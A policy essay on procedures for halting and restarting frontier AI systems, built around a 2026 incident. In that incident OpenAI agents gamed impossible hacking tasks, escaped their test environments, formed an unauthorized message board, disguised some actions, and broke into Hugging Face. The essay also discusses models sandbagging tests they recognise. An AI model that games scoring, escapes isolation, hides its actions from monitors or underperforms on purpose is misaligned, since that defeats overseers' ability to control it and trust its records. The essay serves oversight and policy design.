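An emergency stop should expire by default because one person imposed it on limited evidence. Once a panel has reviewed the evidence and extended the stop, it should stay in force until it is lifted, as a clinical hold does.

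### What the order covers, and how systems stop

The officer knows least at the start, so the first order should be broad and the panel can narrow it later. An order that names one model may miss related models. After the July break-in, OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible. It then halted models derived from the one at fault, and on 29 July it identified and shut down one more version. A different model had earlier regained administrator access to a shared system using material the first agents had left there, so an order may need to cover the system as well as the model.

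Perez warns that several organizations may control parts of the same agent, so stopping it at one point may leave it running elsewhere. He would let authorities order interruptions at the infrastructure level, such as by the cloud company whose computers the agent uses. That gets around an uncooperative developer, but a cloud company can't easily tell a dangerous agent from a customer's payroll system. Authorities should therefore order the developer to stop the agent first, and turn to the cloud company only if that fails.

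Other developers also need a warning because, as Mehta points out, a method that defeats one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its review.

A training run is simplest to stop because the developer can save it and resume later. An agent may be halfway through moving a customer's files, and stopping it then could do more harm than letting it finish the step. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can stop with a button, with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt in a "safe state", but he finds that laws rarely specify what that means.

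The developer should define in advance a safe state for each kind of system to enter when halted. For agents, it could immediately withdraw their passwords and network access and keep a copy of their memory for investigators. A hospital's medical AI assistant could switch to the previous model. Developers could also make an agent halt whenever its permission to run expires without a person renewing it, much as a train stops if the driver lets go of a safety handle.

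Rehearsal matters because a plan that looks sound may fail in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They want developers to publish the result of a test observed by outsiders, or admit that no such test has taken place.

### Reasons, answers and deadlines

The FDA may take 30 days to explain a hold in full. An AI body should explain a halt before the 72 hours run out, because engineers can't start fixing a fault until they know what it is. The explanation should list required corrections separately from recommendations, as a hold letter does. The body should announce the halt on the first day, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

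For each item, the developer can correct the fault, dispute it or offer a different protection that serves the same purpose. The developer should also say what result would prove its answer wrong. For example, if engineers claim that agents can no longer leave the test environment, one successful exit would disprove the claim and trigger another halt.

The reviewer's deadline should depend on the question being reviewed. Testers can check within days whether engineers have closed a particular route to the internet, but learning why a model searched for one takes longer. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The full investigation has to determine whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy addresses that cause.

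The deadline for a review should be counted from when the reviewer has the data. In July, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices studying the break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they went back twice in August, first to clear up how OpenAI had assembled the data they were given and then to work on a more complete set. A fixed deadline counted from the first visit would have forced them to judge from incomplete data.

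### Restarting in stages

OpenAI's restart after July is a useful precedent. The company first restored a limited and more secure way for models to run code, then decided separately whether each type of work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first and held back its largest planned training run pending evidence from smaller ones.

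Restarting safety research first is sensible, but safety research can also be dangerous. The July break-in began in a test of how well models could hack, meant to help OpenAI choose safeguards. The order of restart should depend on what the models can access and do during the work, regardless of its purpose.

Small trials can also miss a danger that appears only among many agents. One agent started the main message board in July, and hundreds joined it. If one agent in 10,000 would start such a board, a trial with 300 agents would have a 97 percent chance of including no such agent. With 3,000 agents the chance falls to 74 percent, and with 30,000 to 5 percent. Each stage should therefore add agents gradually, with a check before each increase, and a clean result at one size shouldn't count as proof of safety at ten times that size.

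### Appeals and decisions not to act

An appeal needs to go to people who took no part in ordering the stop, and they should rule within days. ARI would send appeals to the courts for an expedited ruling and let the stop order lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. A court is independent, but a standing panel with technical members would need less explanation of what the model did. The developer might distrust the panel if the halting body chose its members. The panel could decide technical disputes, and the courts could decide questions of legal power.

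Both developers and evaluators could have the right to appeal. An evaluator who thinks the body is lifting a stop too early has as much reason to object as a developer who thinks it imposed one wrongly. The FDA's appeals process serves only sponsors. Because restarting AI development may endanger people who have no part in the process, an evaluator's appeal could delay the next stage by a few days.

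Perez describes an accident in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Anyone present had the authority to stop the escalator, so no particular person had to explain why they didn't.

A record of decisions not to act gives someone that duty. It should identify the warning, the person who decided, what they knew, why they let work continue and when they will reconsider. Someone other than that person should read these records every month. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution against treating the number of stops as a score, since a high number may mean alert supervisors or careless developers. They think the number of decisions that changed after being challenged is more informative.

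### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given many of them impossible hacking tasks, and they were looking for ways to cheat the scoring. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The last column applies the ten steps.

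| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the draft procedure would require |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around then an internal team notices | An emergency stop of the training runs concerned |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop | A stop, or a signed record of the reasons against one |
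| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that an intruder has taken administrator control of a shared software service | A stop, extended by the panel |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | A restart only after a written answer and a review |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Another emergency stop |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents with the break-in | A stop covering related models and shared systems |
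| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the model mainly responsible | |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest paused training run | The last stage of a restart |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, gives a similar account in a brief of 21 September. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary, engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The panel also warns that stopping this incident does not ensure that people can keep control of more capable systems.

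A monitoring committee would have had two kinds of evidence. One was the unauthorized internet access, which was alarming even as a single case, like the loss of white blood cells in a drug trial. The other was a trend that OpenAI found when it later searched its records. Over the course of a training run that contributed to the model, agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways and communicated without permission more often. A committee that received monthly counts might have noticed the rise. But OpenAI found it using monitors it had improved in hindsight, so the counts available in June would have been less complete.

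A committee would have helped most by seeing reports from different teams. One team noticed the agents' messages in May and another handled the outage in July. The leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board or grasp its importance. But a committee that met every three months might not have met between 26 May and 11 July, so it would have needed a duty officer who received the alerts as they came in.

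The best opportunity for a hold was 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff had already connected the suspicious activity with a particular test, and stopping a test would not have inconvenienced any customers. A regulator could have acted only if OpenAI had told it about the activity. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never intended to release. A procedure limited to released models would not have covered this case.

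An earlier stop alone might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI interrupted the tests in early July, rebuilt the shared service, closed the route that agents had used to gain control and removed the shared password from new research work. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI had fixed the faults it knew about, but it had not changed what led the models to look for faults.

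A letter listing the conditions for restarting on 7 July could have asked for four things:

- OpenAI would test every route out of the environment, including ones that agents had not yet used.
- It would ask every team that worked with these models what they had seen since May.
- It would remove tasks that might be impossible, or give agents a way to report them. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.
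- It would monitor the agents' written reasoning and actions during the tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

The letter should also have asked about failed attempts. OpenAI's log for 6 July records three blocked attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. If agents made them, the behaviour had continued after the repair, but a reviewer who asked only whether any agent had got out would have been told that none had.

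OpenAI could not have met these conditions in two days. Its later restart was much more careful. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. It restarted the large run on 28 August, 34 days after halting the model mainly responsible, once new safety and security requirements were in place. But OpenAI chose those requirements, and its own advisory group and board committee reviewed the work. METR's terms excluded the company's planned remedies, so the investigators who best understood the agents' behaviour had no role in deciding whether the restart was safe.

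### A risk allowance of 1 in 1,000

Every figure in this example is invented except one. A halting body supervises three developers and sets a risk allowance of 1 in 1,000 for the year. It divides the allowance into 100 points, so each point is a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. In January it approves the following work:

| Work | Points for the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A trains a model and uses it internally | 20 | 20 |
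| Developer A releases the model | 15 | 35 |
| Developer B trains a model and uses it internally | 25 | 60 |
| Developer B runs agents with internet access | 24 | 84 |

Developer B's agents are estimated to use two points a month, on the assumption that their restrictions will fail in one deployment in 100. On 1 April the agents break into another company's computers, and the body stops them. Investigators find that the restrictions had actually failed in one deployment in 20, so the agents had been using ten points a month. They had used 30 points in their first three months instead of six. With the 60 points for the other work, the total is 90.

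By 1 July Developer B has corrected the fault, and reviewers agree that the agents again carry a risk of two points a month. Restarting that day would use 12 points over the six months left, but only ten points remain. The agents must therefore wait until 1 August, when five months are left, even though the fault is fixed. The body should state in writing that no further repair is required, because otherwise the developer's engineers might spend July looking for a defect that doesn't exist.

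In September, Developer C asks to release a model that would use three points. Developer C has had no incidents and has completed its tests, but all 100 points are committed, so it must wait for the next allowance unless Developer A withdraws its model early. This will seem unfair, because Developer B's fault caused the delay. To reduce the unfairness, the body could give each developer its own share of the allowance and let those that exceed their share borrow only from their own share for the following year.

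The example treats the estimates as known, but they would be disputed. Suppose that Developer C's own staff estimated the risk of its release at one point and outside evaluators estimated it at nine. A body that trusts both equally should count the release as five points, the average, because each estimate is equally likely to be right. Disagreements can be far wider. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report. Spread evenly, that is about 1 percent a year, ten times the whole allowance, so a body that accepted his figure would have to stop nearly everything in January.

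### Rivals, and Amodei's call to slow down

A company that stops alone may fall behind rivals that continue. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. He promised access for embedded evaluators and proposed that developers coordinate checkpoints tied to their models' capabilities. But he wrote that democracies feel they must stay ahead of China, and he thought more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

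The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, according to Perez. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind added that the details still needed work. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, had already signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for the opposing view that companies should get the engineering right instead of slowing down, with independent evaluators acting much as financial auditors do.

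Critics who share the aim find the proposal incomplete. Perez objects that it addresses the pace of development but not who may stop a system already running, or on what evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that an evaluator who can inspect systems and publish findings but can't order anything is still an auditor. Amodei had compared his evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors can freeze a product or block a dividend.

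Pacing and halting can support each other if the checkpoints have consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each developer publish how long it takes to build a new model, how long independent reviewers take to check one, and a rule for what reviewers must finish before the next step begins. Suppose a developer produces a model every two months and each full review takes three. After a year, it has built six models and reviewers have finished checking four. Under the rule, the developer would have to wait for the reviewers or pay for more of them. This fits what Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told her followers in August. According to Axios, she argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay.

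A developer that stops still risks losing ground to rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the binding stops take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, as a treaty does. This protects the first to sign, but it lets one essential developer hold up the rest. Rivalry is less of a problem for stops that respond to a specific danger than for a general slowdown, because a developer whose agents are out of control has its own reasons to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over concerns about its cyber capabilities. It made that commitment without a treaty. But Fortune described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look safest without slowing so much that customers would leave, which leaves little room for a long stop. Stops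 under a risk allowance must be required by law, because they restrain developers that have done nothing wrong.

### Nobody asked the people at risk

Trial participants agree to the risks and can leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a yes "only counts if a no was possible", and the people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have not been given that choice. Even a good halting procedure can't supply their consent.

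Medicine has rules for research on people who can't consent, such as patients who arrive at a hospital unconscious. US regulations require more oversight for these trials. Researchers must have a monitoring committee, consult the community where the trial will take place, and publish its plans and risks beforehand. The parallel with AI is incomplete, because such a trial must offer its participants a prospect of direct benefit, and an AI developer makes no such promise to each person it puts at risk. But it does support letting elected bodies decide how large the risk allowance should be, after public hearings.

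### Models that behave differently when watched

Unlike a drug, a model may change its behavior because it is being tested. Mehta cites research showing that frontier models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognize, so a model might behave well through every stage of a restart and return to its old conduct afterwards. The records of a model's actions may also be false. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 percent of the July transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale.

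A model's ability to recognize tests weakens the evidence for lifting a stop much more than the evidence for imposing one. A model that breaks out of a test environment has shown that it can and will do so, whether or not it knew about the test, but good behaviour proves little because the model may be pretending. The restart conditions should therefore rely partly on protections that work regardless, such as cutting off network access, and partly on logs kept by systems that the model can't reach. Reviewers should also monitor the model's ordinary work after the restart, since a model has more trouble recognizing a test that looks the same as its job.

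Mehta makes a related allowance in a formula for how much damage a misbehaving model could do. The formula multiplies the computing power behind a model by its autonomy and its reach into other systems. A perfectly isolated model would score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum for reach above a certain level of capability. The July agents got out of environments that were also meant to be isolated.

### Speed, staff and false alarms

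The 30 days apply to the restart. Agents can break into a company over a weekend, which is a reason to stop quickly but not to restart quickly. In July the restart came after two days, which was far too soon. Faster research does mean that a month's delay holds back more progress. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, it loses as much progress in a 30-day stop as it once would have in 60 days. The five-day track for simple corrections is meant to limit the longer delay to the cases that need it.

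Independent experts are scarce. ARI says that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists, and proposes that the government do the examinations itself, with special authority to hire and pay specialists. The three people who carried out METR's July investigation had to leave much of the reading of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Sharing staff would help more than lowering the standard. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. Staffing two duty posts for each of five developers would therefore take 50 people, while staffing two posts that cover all five would take ten. Panels could draw on academics who serve a few days a month, as members of monitoring committees do. Mehta would also let developers' staff take part if they recuse themselves from cases involving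 their own employer. This would add expertise, but they might still treat a rival leniently because the decision would set the standard for their own company.

A false stop can be expensive. In August, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that OpenAI's investigation cost $4 million to $15 million in computing alone, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Suppose that a stop costs $10 million a day and that nine in ten emergency stops prove unnecessary. Ten three-day stops would cost $300 million. They would be worthwhile if the one justified stop prevented more than $300 million in expected damage, an amount that a serious accident at a frontier developer could easily exceed. Ten 30-day stops would cost $3 billion, so the panel should require stronger evidence to extend a stop than the officer needed to order it.

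Mistaken stops cost money, and after several of them, staff may hesitate to order the next one and customers may build ways around it. Every mistaken stop should therefore lead to a change in the trigger that caused it. The body should make that change between emergencies and publish it, so that a developer can't negotiate a looser trigger while its own work is on hold.
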